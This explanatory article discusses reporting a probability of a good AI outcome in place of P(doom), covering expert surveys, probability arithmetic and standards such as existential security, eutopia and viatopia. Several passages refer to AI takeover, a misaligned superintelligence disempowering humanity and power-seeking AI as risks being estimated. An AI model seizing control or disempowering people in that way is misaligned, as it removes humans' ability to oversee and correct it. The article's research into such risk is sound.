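# Reporting the Probability of a Good AI Outcome Instead of the Probability of Doom

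## What a doom probability says and why some want a good-outcome figure instead

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. It began as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, where the programmer Tim Tyler apparently first used it in 2009. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI. Estimates now range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

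All of these are subjective probabilities. Nobody can run the coming century repeatedly and count the disasters, so the number expresses a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the event won't happen) to 100% (certainty that it will). For ordinary events, one can ask what odds a person would accept on a bet, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out. Well-informed people hold very different numbers, and one person's number can shift. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), published his estimates in 2023 and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) reports that the blogger's estimate was 3.38% about a year earlier, a fivefold rise that matters more than the decimals.

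People mostly use a doom probability to find out quickly where someone stands. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, asks his guests for theirs because he finds that their policy views often follow from it. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, one answered above 90% and the other below 0.1%. Economists also use such probabilities in models of how much spending on AI safety would be worthwhile.

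Some writers would rather report a good-outcome probability, which is the probability that the future meets a stated standard of goodness. This figure adds new information unless "doom" already covers every outcome that falls short of that standard, in which case it is just one minus the probability of doom.

### What the word covers

Extinction is the clearest case of doom, and many listeners think of it as the only one. Doom can also mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Existential catastrophe is broader still. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Existential risk*, which draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, includes an unrecoverable collapse and even a permanent failure to reach a good state that was possible.

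In 2023, Christiano gave different probabilities for three of these events, and any of them could have been his honest answer to a question about P(doom). He gave a 22% probability to AI takeover. He gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars in a period of rapid change, accounted for 9. He gave a 46% probability to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. That figure combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 more for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo.

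People can disagree even about what counts as "loss of most future value". The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacing humans with other beings, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the morally relevant properties that made humans special. "Curtailed potential" also covers very different outcomes, as a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Taboo P(doom)* points out. It can describe a civilisation that never recovers from a pandemic, or one that flourishes across a whole galaxy but has lost its chance at the rest of the universe, which few of its inhabitants would call doom.

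Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the long-run future, tries to draw an exact boundary between catastrophe and survival in its *Better Futures* series. The series sets the value of a best feasible future at 100%, and counts something as a catastrophe only if it has almost guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On that definition, a takeover need not be a catastrophe, since the world that follows may well contain something of value. A civilisation permanently stuck at 0.2% of its potential value would also count as having survived.

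King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, observes that speakers differ on the period they mean as well as the event, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI kills everyone at any time, ever. A reader of King's post adds that the number doesn't specify what humanity does in response. This can change the estimate considerably. Christiano put the overall chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but at around 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, though he warned that "no effort" was itself a blurry condition. People also differ in whether they report what their own reasoning suggests or what they believe after taking colleagues' views into account. Hinton has given both, above 50% for his independent impression and 10 to 20% all things considered.

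This matters in conversation because the speaker and listener may have different events in mind. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, discusses this problem. A statement about extinction, for example, leaves open what the speaker expects for humanity's potential more broadly. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A poll of 21 volunteers can't show how common that view is, but it does show that a speaker can't assume everyone uses a definition that includes disempowerment.

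### What AI safety leaders answered in 2026

A good current set of estimates comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading people in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more, which pulls the mean above the median.

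The wording seems more precise than "doom", and it fixes a date, but it was still open to interpretation. One respondent refused to count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. Another put extinction below 10% and disempowerment well above that, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The question also doesn't mention AI, and one respondent who thought extinction hard to bring about said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore close to a P(doom) but not equivalent to one, since it can include outcomes that may not be bad or that AI didn't cause.

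It is also the view of a selected group. People who think the risk is negligible don't spend their careers on it, and one critic complained that the guest list favoured particular views even within the field. A much larger 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals found a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within a hundred years. The different populations probably explain much of the gap, though AI also advanced quickly in the more than two years between the surveys.

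### Two rules of probability

Moving from a doom figure to a good-outcome figure takes two pieces of arithmetic. The complement rule holds that an event and its negation sum to one:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

Subtracting the Summit's median of 25% from 100% gives a 75% chance that humanity reaches 2100 neither extinct nor permanently disempowered. The subtraction is valid only if both figures use the same definition of the event and the same period, and it adds no information. The 75% is also not the chance that things go well, because it includes every future that avoids the named disaster through 2100. Such a future could be splendid, mediocre, or miserable with people still running their own affairs, and it could still meet its catastrophe in 2101.

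For that one needs the product rule. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose someone accepts the 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe and thinks that, if humanity does avoid it, there is a 40% chance (a number invented for this example) that the future meets some standard of flourishing. The chance of both is then 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%. Catastrophe has a 25% chance, and the remaining 45% covers middle outcomes, which are neither catastrophic nor good by the chosen standard. This person could accurately report either 30% or 75% as a headline figure.

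When the probabilities of two events are multiplied, the second must be estimated on the assumption that the first happens. Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20% for doom is an example. Its inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a chance above 50% that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so some other input must have lowered the estimate. The second number assumes that human-level AI already exists. Estimating it without that assumption would double-count the doubt about whether such AI will arrive.

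A commenter on King's post wanted P(doom) reported as two numbers, the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks) and the chance of doom given AGI. Reporting both can reveal a disagreement that the total hides, between people who would want quite different policies. One person may say 10% because they think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Another may say 10% because they think AGI is certain to arrive and has a 10% chance of ending in disaster.

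### The case for a positive headline

A doom probability identifies an outcome to avoid but gives no further direction. A good-outcome probability also gives people something to aim for, because nobody can state one without first saying what would count as good. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) makes the underlying argument about priorities in *Introducing Better Futures*, though he does not propose a headline number there. He separates Surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) from Flourishing (the quality of the future if humanity does avoid them), and he thinks work on the two deserves roughly comparable priority. He also thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one particular vision of utopia, and he prefers to aim for a state from which society could find its own way to a near-best future.

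His argument also gives the most quantitative reason for preferring a good-outcome figure, which is that a doom figure leaves out losses short of catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth, on average, 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would raise the expected value as much as eliminating the 20% risk.

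If S is the chance of survival and F is the fraction of value achieved given survival, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), which exceeds one whenever S is larger than F. MacAskill, replying to readers on LessWrong, said that with F at 10% his comparison holds as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90%. He added that his own estimate of the risk was a little under the 20% used in the example. The ratio shrinks as the risk grows, and Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* concedes that the argument fails for readers with a very high P(doom).

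F is a share of value, so the 8% is an expected value and not the probability of a good future. The comparison also measures only how much there is to gain. MacAskill regards the uncertainty over whether anyone can do much to improve Flourishing as the strongest objection to his view. Still, the people who supply doom figures seem open to his view. In the February 2026 survey, respondents leaned towards more resources for work on better futures (a mean of +0.51 on a scale from −2 to +2) and very slightly towards fewer for work on misaligned AI takeover (−0.14).

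The remaining reason for preferring a good-outcome figure is that it may motivate people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* was willing to help with the project because they thought an optimistic target was a good way to get people thinking about the future. The reader of King's post who wanted it to mention humanity's response complained that doom figures sound like constants of nature and so make people feel that trying is futile. Neither commenter offers data for these hunches about psychology.

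### The worry about false reassurance

But some fear that a hopeful number will make people relax when they shouldn't. A hopeful forecast may already assume the work that people would then be tempted to stop doing. In his blog post *AI Tweets* (2026), Jeff Kaufman writes that AI has a very real chance of killing everyone, but that he thinks it probably won't because he expects a lot of people to work very hard to prevent it. If enough people heard only "probably won't" and decided the work wasn't needed, the forecast would no longer be justified.

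The evidence for this fear is anecdotal. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a 2021 study of how AI systems might seize power, a reader argued that people given a cautious range anchor on its lowest number. The commenter cited a 2017 summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence at 1 to 10% over the next hundred years. According to the commenter, who relied on private correspondence, more than 80% of specialists at the time put it above 10%. The commenter also recalled that the wording of an early draft by Christiano led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was unlikely. These are one person's recollections of how others read a text, and both concern risk estimates rather than good-outcome figures. But if soft wording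 about danger can mislead readers in this way, a headline that omits the danger could mislead them at least as much.

How much a good-outcome figure could falsely reassure people depends on what it counts as good. Listeners may take "75% that we avoid catastrophe" to mean "75% that all will be well". The 30% from the worked example describes the same beliefs but would reassure hardly anyone.

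## Choosing which good outcome the figure stands for

People who write about the long-run future have proposed different standards for a good outcome. The least demanding is that humanity avoids permanent disaster, and the most demanding is that it achieves a future nearly as good as the best one within reach.

### The OK outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "OK outcome" for any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The term is part of his rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome. That probability is one minus the probability of existential catastrophe. It is appealing mainly because anyone who has estimated existential risk already has the figure and can state it without describing an ideal society.

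An OK outcome requires more than survival, though. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill corrected a writer who had treated 20 percentage points of existential risk as an 80% chance of survival. Some existential catastrophes leave people alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper arguing against Maxipok, mentions a misaligned superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. To use invented numbers, if extinction has a 12% chance and existential catastrophes with survivors have another 8%, the chance of survival is 88% and the chance of an OK outcome is 80%.

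The standard also contains a threshold that speakers rarely state. The definition that Greaves examines most closely describes an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She accepts that "large" is somewhat arbitrary and suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. An event that destroys 70% of that value is a catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but is compatible with an OK outcome if it is 90%.

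A bigger problem is that the figure can rise while the future gets worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If we ignore other risks and set the value of civilisation without the world government at 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Someone trying to maximise the probability of an OK outcome would therefore choose the world government, gaining one percentage point of probability but losing four units of expected value.

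Bostrom's partial answer is that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they do (a claim known as dichotomy), nearly every OK outcome is also an excellent one.

### Existential security

Most doom figures cover the period up to some date, often 2100. Ord's term "existential security" also covers the rest of the future, because it means a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He wants humanity to treat risk as a budget, so that the total over all future centuries remains small. He doesn't require zero risk, which he considers impossible.

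The total depends on a product. If r₁ is the risk in the first period, r₂ the risk in the second given that humanity has got through the first, and so on, then

P(no catastrophe in n periods) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% per century and never changes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 99.9% over one century, but only about 37% over 1,000 centuries (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Over 10,000 centuries it is less than one in 20,000.

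Now suppose the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …, which levels off at about 81% however long the future lasts. This world is a hundred times more dangerous than the other one in its first century, but it has a better chance of avoiding catastrophe over any span longer than about 207 centuries.

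The sum of the risks explains the difference. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, and 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … never adds up to more than 20%, so humanity has at least an 80% chance of avoiding them all. If the risk stays constant, the sum grows without limit. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, so the risks add up to 10% and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is a little above 90%.

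The risk of catastrophe has to fall fast enough for its sum over time to stay small. People sometimes summarise this as the risk having to keep falling, but that isn't enough. Suppose the risk is 1/10 in the first century, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for n centuries is then 9/(n + 9), which is about 8% after 100 centuries and below 1% after 1,000. The risk can also stay constant if it is small enough for the time available. If some physical limit would end civilisation after a trillion years anyway, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over that time.

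Uncertainty about the risk changes the calculation too. Suppose a forecaster thinks the lasting risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% per century. The chance of staying safe for 1,000 centuries is 100% in the first case and about 14% in the second, which averages to 57%. Putting the average risk of 0.1% into the formula for every century would wrongly give 37%. The formula still holds if the forecaster lowers r as the centuries pass, since each safe century is some evidence that the risk is zero.

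A security figure can give the probability that humanity ever reaches a secure state or the probability that it never suffers an existential catastrophe, and its author should say which. The two probabilities are close if "secure" is defined strictly. In the halving example, the total risk remaining after the fifth century is about 0.6%, so one could reasonably call humanity secure from then on. Humanity has an 82% chance of getting that far and an 81% chance of never having a catastrophe. With a looser definition, the two could differ by a lot.

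The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* lists focusing on cumulative risk, instead of risk per period, among the errors people make when they calculate the value of reducing risk. Removing all of this century's risk raises the long-run chance from 81% to 90% in the halving world, but in the world with a constant 0.1% risk it raises the 1,000-century chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, because 999 equally risky centuries remain. An author who reports a high chance of lasting security is therefore making a claim about what later generations will do. That chance depends heavily on the risk in distant centuries, such as the fiftieth, and nobody has much evidence about it.

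Security addresses the complaint that a world could be intact in 2100 and ruined in 2101, but it is a weaker guide to how good the future would be. A secure civilisation has kept its potential but may never do much with it. It could settle into comfortable habits, treat some class of beings badly without noticing, or decide never to leave one planet. The safeguards could also have drawbacks, as in the world-government example, where the safer world is the less valuable one. Ord treats security as only the first phase of a longer plan, followed by a long period of reflection on what to aim for and then the attempt to achieve it.

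### Existential hope

Some people may want a number for the upside that measures more than the absence of a downside. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) supplied a term for one in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They arrived at it while trying to define existential catastrophe, relying mainly on two imaginary dictatorships as examples.

In their first case, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano wrecks agriculture and kills everyone. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the regime had already destroyed most of what mattered, and something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Bostrom's broader definition, which includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, correctly places the catastrophe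 at the takeover.

Their second case adds a slight chance that humanity escapes, which makes it unclear whether Bostrom's definition applies. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first case. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes.

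The escape also needs a name, because it restores most of what the takeover removed. "Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" calls it an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. An existential eucatastrophe is an event that leaves much more expected value after it than there was before, and existential hope is the chance of such an event. The paper's main past example is the origin of life, and Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible one. Her possible future examples include successful space settlement and "friendly" advanced AI.

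The chance of a eucatastrophe is easy to confuse with the chance that the future turns out well, but the two can be very different. Suppose the future has an expected value of 50 on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best feasible). A dictatorship then takes over, leaving a 1% chance of an escape that would put everything back as it was, so the expected value drops to 0.5. If the escape happens, the expected value rises a hundredfold, back to 50. Humanity has then had both a catastrophe and a eucatastrophe, but its prospects are the same as at the start, with no guarantee of a good future. Oddly, the expected-value definition also means that a world that escapes and then thrives for a billion years doesn't qualify as OK, because it has still had an existential catastrophe.

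Confidence creates the opposite problem. If the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, a pessimist who gives the good future a 10% chance has an expected value of 10. Learning that humanity had secured the good future would multiply that by ten, which is a eucatastrophe, so the pessimist has 10% existential hope. An optimist who gives the same future a 90% chance has an expected value of 90, and success would raise it by only a ninth, which is too little to be a eucatastrophe. Greaves notes more generally that an outcome that is already nearly certain is close to being the status quo.

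Greaves's version of existential hope requires an increase in expected value comparable to, or greater than, the existing expected value. If that means at least a doubling, and no future is worse than extinction, the probability of such an event can't exceed 50%. An event with probability p that would take expected value from V to at least 2V already contributes at least p × 2V to V, so p is at most one half. Because good news can't raise the figure above that limit, it is a poor headline for anyone who wants to report how likely a good future is.

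Greaves has other doubts about how useful the concept of existential hope is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people who work to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes are seeking to increase existential hope, while people who avert specific threats are reducing existential risk. Greaves finds the link between preparedness and hope obscure. If what comes is a series of new dangers, preparing for it is just a general way to reduce risk.

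She also shows that one action can both increase hope and reduce risk. Suppose S would make the future far better, as a good settlement over advanced AI might, and its chance is neither very high nor very low. With a value of 100 if S happens, 10 if it doesn't, and a 50% chance of each, the expected value is 55. S would raise that by 45 and its failure would lower it by 45. Raising the chance of S by one percentage point therefore adds a point of hope and removes a point of risk. It can do only one of these when S is nearly certain or nearly impossible, or when only one of the two outcomes is naturally an event. For instance, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one isn't.

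Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people could make more likely. For a published figure, the concept seems most useful as a prompt to name a specific turning point and give its probability, alongside a separate estimate of how the future ends up.

### Shares of the best possible value

A more direct approach is to say how much of the achievable value a future must contain. Yudkowsky did this in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on Manifold, where people trade on forecasts using play money. The market counts an outcome as "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum value attainable through a very successful transition to superhuman AI, and existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fate. His benchmark for that maximum is an AI that acts, as he has proposed, on what humanity would want if it knew more and had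 thought longer.

Traders in the market bet on the reason for an okay outcome, assuming there is one, so the prices don't estimate how likely an okay outcome is. On a copy of the page from July 2025 or later, the leading answer, at 17%, was roughly that training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind just works. It would be a mistake to quote that as a 17% chance of AI going well. Yudkowsky also cautions that splitting the good outcome into many named stories (known as unpacking) can make it seem more probable.

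A future can meet one of Yudkowsky's two conditions and fail the other. If everyone now alive died early in the transition, the outcome would fail even if it achieved 95% of the attainable value. His one exception is a scenario in which present civilisation collapses before powerful AI arrives and a wiser one later succeeds, which counts as okay even if many current people die.

A reader on LessWrong objected to the 20% threshold, asking why 20% should be okay when 0.00002% is not, given how much the reachable universe contains. In the reader's example, an AI takes almost everything and leaves humanity a sliver as a kind of pension. The reader expected life in that future to feel great. Another reader complained that it is fairly disingenuous to predict a bad outcome for humans from AI while counting hundreds of galaxies full of thriving humans as bad.

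One reply calls the 20% level arbitrary and personal, a matter of what its author would settle for given how bad things look. Another defends it on grounds of scale. Both 20% and 0.00002% feel like infinity today, but the first is a million times larger, and people who could have had a million times more might come to care about the difference. A third commenter thinks the answer depends on whose perspective one takes. If value rises roughly in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, getting only 0.00002% is a near-total loss, though it could be everything the people alive now ever hoped for.

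That last reply seems right, and it is a reason to report two numbers instead of the one in Yudkowsky's definition. Most listeners want to know the chance that people alive today are spared an awful fate. Someone setting priorities for the very long run cares more about the chance that humanity achieves a given share of its possible value. A low figure for the combined standard could reflect worry about either, and a frightened reader will usually assume the worry is about people alive today.

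Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill offer more carefully defined thresholds in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. Their "best feasible future" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great future" has at least 50% of its value, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, has at least 90%. ("Eu" is Greek for "good", where the "u" in utopia comes from a word for "no".)

Forethought gives such percentages meaning by comparing gambles. A future has at least half the value of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is at least as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and near-term extinction. A future is a eutopia if getting it for certain is at least as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of near-term extinction. These are judgements about which prospect to hope for, so someone could think the gamble better and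 still think it very wrong to impose that risk on everybody else.

The gambles show how demanding the thresholds might be. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like, with war replaced by bargaining, environmental damage reversed and very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Most people would presumably call that a good outcome. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the argument, compares getting this world for sure with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. It grants that intuition strongly favours the sure thing but argues that this intuition is mistaken. If so, the common-sense utopia is worth less than 10% of the best future. It would fall far short of the mostly-great standard and, on a similar scale, would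 not meet even Yudkowsky's "okay".

The argument is that a single flaw can remove most of the future's value, often without anyone noticing. If a world's value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives in it, a civilisation confined to one solar system could be worth a billionth of one that fills a galaxy. Digital minds might vastly outnumber biological people, so giving them too few rights, or too many, could outweigh everything else. A society might fill the universe with blissful experience when friendship and understanding were what mattered, or the reverse. History is a reason for concern, since most past societies accepted slavery or the subjugation of women, often without recognising the wrong.

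Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore treat value as a product of many factors. If there are five, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that gets 0.8 on every one has a value of 0.8⁵, or 33% of the maximum, so it isn't mostly great even though it scores well on everything. It would need about 0.87 on each factor to reach 50% and about 0.98 to reach 90%.

Forecasting can't settle whether the product is the right model, because that is a moral question. Two people could agree on every event of the next thousand years and still report very different chances of eutopia, because one thinks that happy, free people are nearly all that matters and the other thinks that scale matters enormously. The benchmark can also change. Someone who comes to believe that far better futures are feasible must rate every other future lower, even though those futures haven't changed.

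Thresholds also lose information. Forethought points out that 50% has no special significance. By its definition of value, going from 10% to 20% of the best future is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%, but only the second gain changes the probability of a mostly-great future.

MacAskill's "Flourishing" score is an expected value, so it doesn't determine any of these probabilities. A score of 10% could mean a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of something worthless. It could also mean that every surviving future is worth exactly 10% of the best one, in which case the chance of a mostly-great future is zero. The score does limit the probabilities if no surviving future is worse than extinction. A probability p of reaching at least a share t of the best value then adds at least p × t to the score, so p is at most the score divided by t. The table applies this limit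 to MacAskill's illustrative figures, a score of 10% and an 80% chance of survival. It treats Yudkowsky's maximum and the best feasible future as the same, though they may differ slightly.

| Standard | Share of best value required | Highest possible chance, given survival | Highest possible chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" (value condition only) | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Mostly-great future | 50% | 20% | 16% |
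| Eutopia | 90% | 11% | 9% |

The lowest possible chance is zero in every row.

### Viatopia

MacAskill prefers a target he calls viatopia, roughly "by way of this place", to any fixed utopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. MacAskill compares humanity to lost adventurers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

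The idea is a response to two other ways of thinking about the future. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, but later generations have regularly found their ideals appalling. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time without a larger goal. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in that approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when superintelligent AI raises many huge problems at once. It doesn't settle, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to build wisdom and security.

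MacAskill describes viatopia by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever else they want. A society might also have primary goods, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. MacAskill adds conditions for steering well, including keeping many futures open, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional. One possible version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable and safe period in which humanity would work out what the best society is.

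Viatopia is a more practical subject for a probability than eutopia because it could arrive much sooner and observers could look for several of its components. It also requires more than existential security, since a safe society that had stopped reflecting on its values wouldn't qualify.

But forecasters still need to say what probability of a near-best future counts as "on track". A society with a 60% chance might be on track in one forecaster's view and not in another's. A forecast of viatopia also doesn't replace a forecast of the final outcome. If the chance of reaching viatopia is 40% and the chance of a near-best future from there is 60% (both figures are invented), that route contributes 24 percentage points to the chance of eutopia. Anyone who reports the 40% should make clear that it is the chance of reaching a good position.

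### Whether people can agree on what is good

An objection that can seem fatal to all of the value thresholds is that people agree about what is terrible but not about what is good. It came up on the Effective Altruism Forum after the researcher Eric Neyman wrote that people underrate the work of making the future go well if AI doesn't take over. A reply quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who suspects that statements treating "the value of the future" as well defined mean less than they seem to. His example was a definition of "strong utopia" as a future that realises at least 95% of its potential value.

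The commenter who quoted him argued that bad outcomes are easier to agree on because few people hold moral views on which death and suffering aren't so bad. The commenter added that people now mostly want the same scarce things, such as money and health, but that if AI made nearly everything except status and identity abundant, their hidden moral disagreements would become apparent.

Forethought lists how people with different moral outlooks see the world today. Opponents of abortion see a moral catastrophe in more than 70 million abortions a year, and many religious people see one in the fact that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Socialists see one in extreme inequality, and cosmopolitans in the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. These people wouldn't agree on what a 90% future contains, so two of them could each report a 30% chance of eutopia while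 hoping for worlds that can't both exist.

But the same list weakens the other half of the objection, because it consists of disagreements about what is terrible. Even the badness of extinction is disputed. Greaves notes that it depends on contested questions, including whether failing to create happy people is a loss and how heavily suffering should weigh against happiness. Some people think an early end to humanity would be a net good because of what humans do to animals. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen treats whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable as a serious question.

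These are minority views, and nearly everyone would hate to see their family killed, so people do largely agree that a violent end to everyone now alive would be bad. They agree much less about existential catastrophe in the full sense, because judging that humanity has lost most of its potential requires some idea of what that potential was for. Anyone who rejects a eutopia figure on Byrnes's grounds should have similar doubts about a P(doom) that includes "curtailed potential".

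A probability of eutopia can depend on a moral view and still be meaningful. Forethought suggests that readers who don't believe in objective moral facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. The speaker's own reflective values then determine what counts as eutopia. Those values are definite, though hard to know, and the listener has to ask whose they are.

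Existential security and viatopia avoid some of the dispute, because people with opposed ideals can all want humanity to survive long enough to pursue them, and can all use knowledge, wealth and peace. But someone certain of their religion may see no benefit in keeping many futures open, and may think that a society that encourages everyone to revise their values will lead people into error. Someone who thinks that humanity does more harm than good won't welcome its lasting safety. The definition of viatopia also includes the term "near-best", so people may still disagree about whether society is on track for such a future.

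When defining catastrophe, Greaves discusses another option, replacing evaluative words with descriptive ones that pick out the important cases. But people with different values will think the description has missed something. She isn't convinced that either kind of definition makes discussion across moral disagreement easier. People using an evaluative definition agree that the event would be good but argue about which events qualify, whereas a descriptive definition settles which events qualify and leaves them arguing about how good those events would be.

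For a published probability, the descriptive kind looks better, because a forecast is about whether something happens. A forecaster could give the chance that by 2200 at least 95% of people live free from poverty and war, under governments they can remove, and the annual risk of extinction is below a stated level. A reader who finds that world godless, or far too small, could still use the number and judge the outcome by their own values.

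## Calculating the chance of a good outcome when outcomes are not binary

Once a forecaster has chosen a standard for a good outcome, the chance of meeting it depends on more than the chance of disaster. Every future either contains an AI takeover or doesn't, and in principle a future of either kind could be good. Let d be the chance of takeover, g the chance of a good outcome if there is no takeover, and h the chance of a good outcome despite one. By the product rule, the chance of a good future without a takeover is (1 − d) × g, and the chance of a good future with one is d × h. No future belongs to both groups, so the two chances add up:

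P(good) = (1 − d)g + d·h

If g is 1 and h is 0, the outcome is good exactly when there is no takeover, and the formula reduces to 1 − d. With any other values between 0 and 1, the answer matches 1 − d only by coincidence. For example, if d is 25%, g is 90% and h is 30%, the formula gives 67.5% + 7.5% = 75%. This equals 1 − d because a good future under AI rule is exactly as likely as a disappointing one without it, at 7.5% each.

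Here d covers only takeover, so the risk that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ruins the future without a takeover lowers g. If d covered every existential catastrophe, h would be zero under any standard for a good outcome that excludes such catastrophes.

### Neyman's estimate

Eric Neyman thinks people underrate work on making the future go well without an AI takeover, a view that rests on estimates of both d and g. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a collection of brief LessWrong posts, he puts the chance of no AI takeover at 75% and the chance that the future goes "extremely well" if there is no takeover at 20%. He gives no figure for h there, so we assume for now that it is zero. The chance of an extremely good future is then 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. The chance of takeover is 25%, and the remaining 60% (0.75 × 0.80) is the chance that the future avoids takeover but does not go extremely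 well.

That 60% is mostly middle outcomes, but it also includes any disaster that AI takeover doesn't cause. Subtracting Neyman's 25% takeover risk from 100% would give 75%, five times his 15% chance of an extremely good future.

Neyman uses the two numbers to compare kinds of work. On his figures, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.20 points to the chance of an extremely good future, while raising g by one point adds 0.75 points. He also thinks g is fairly easy to influence, though several people who replied to him doubted that.

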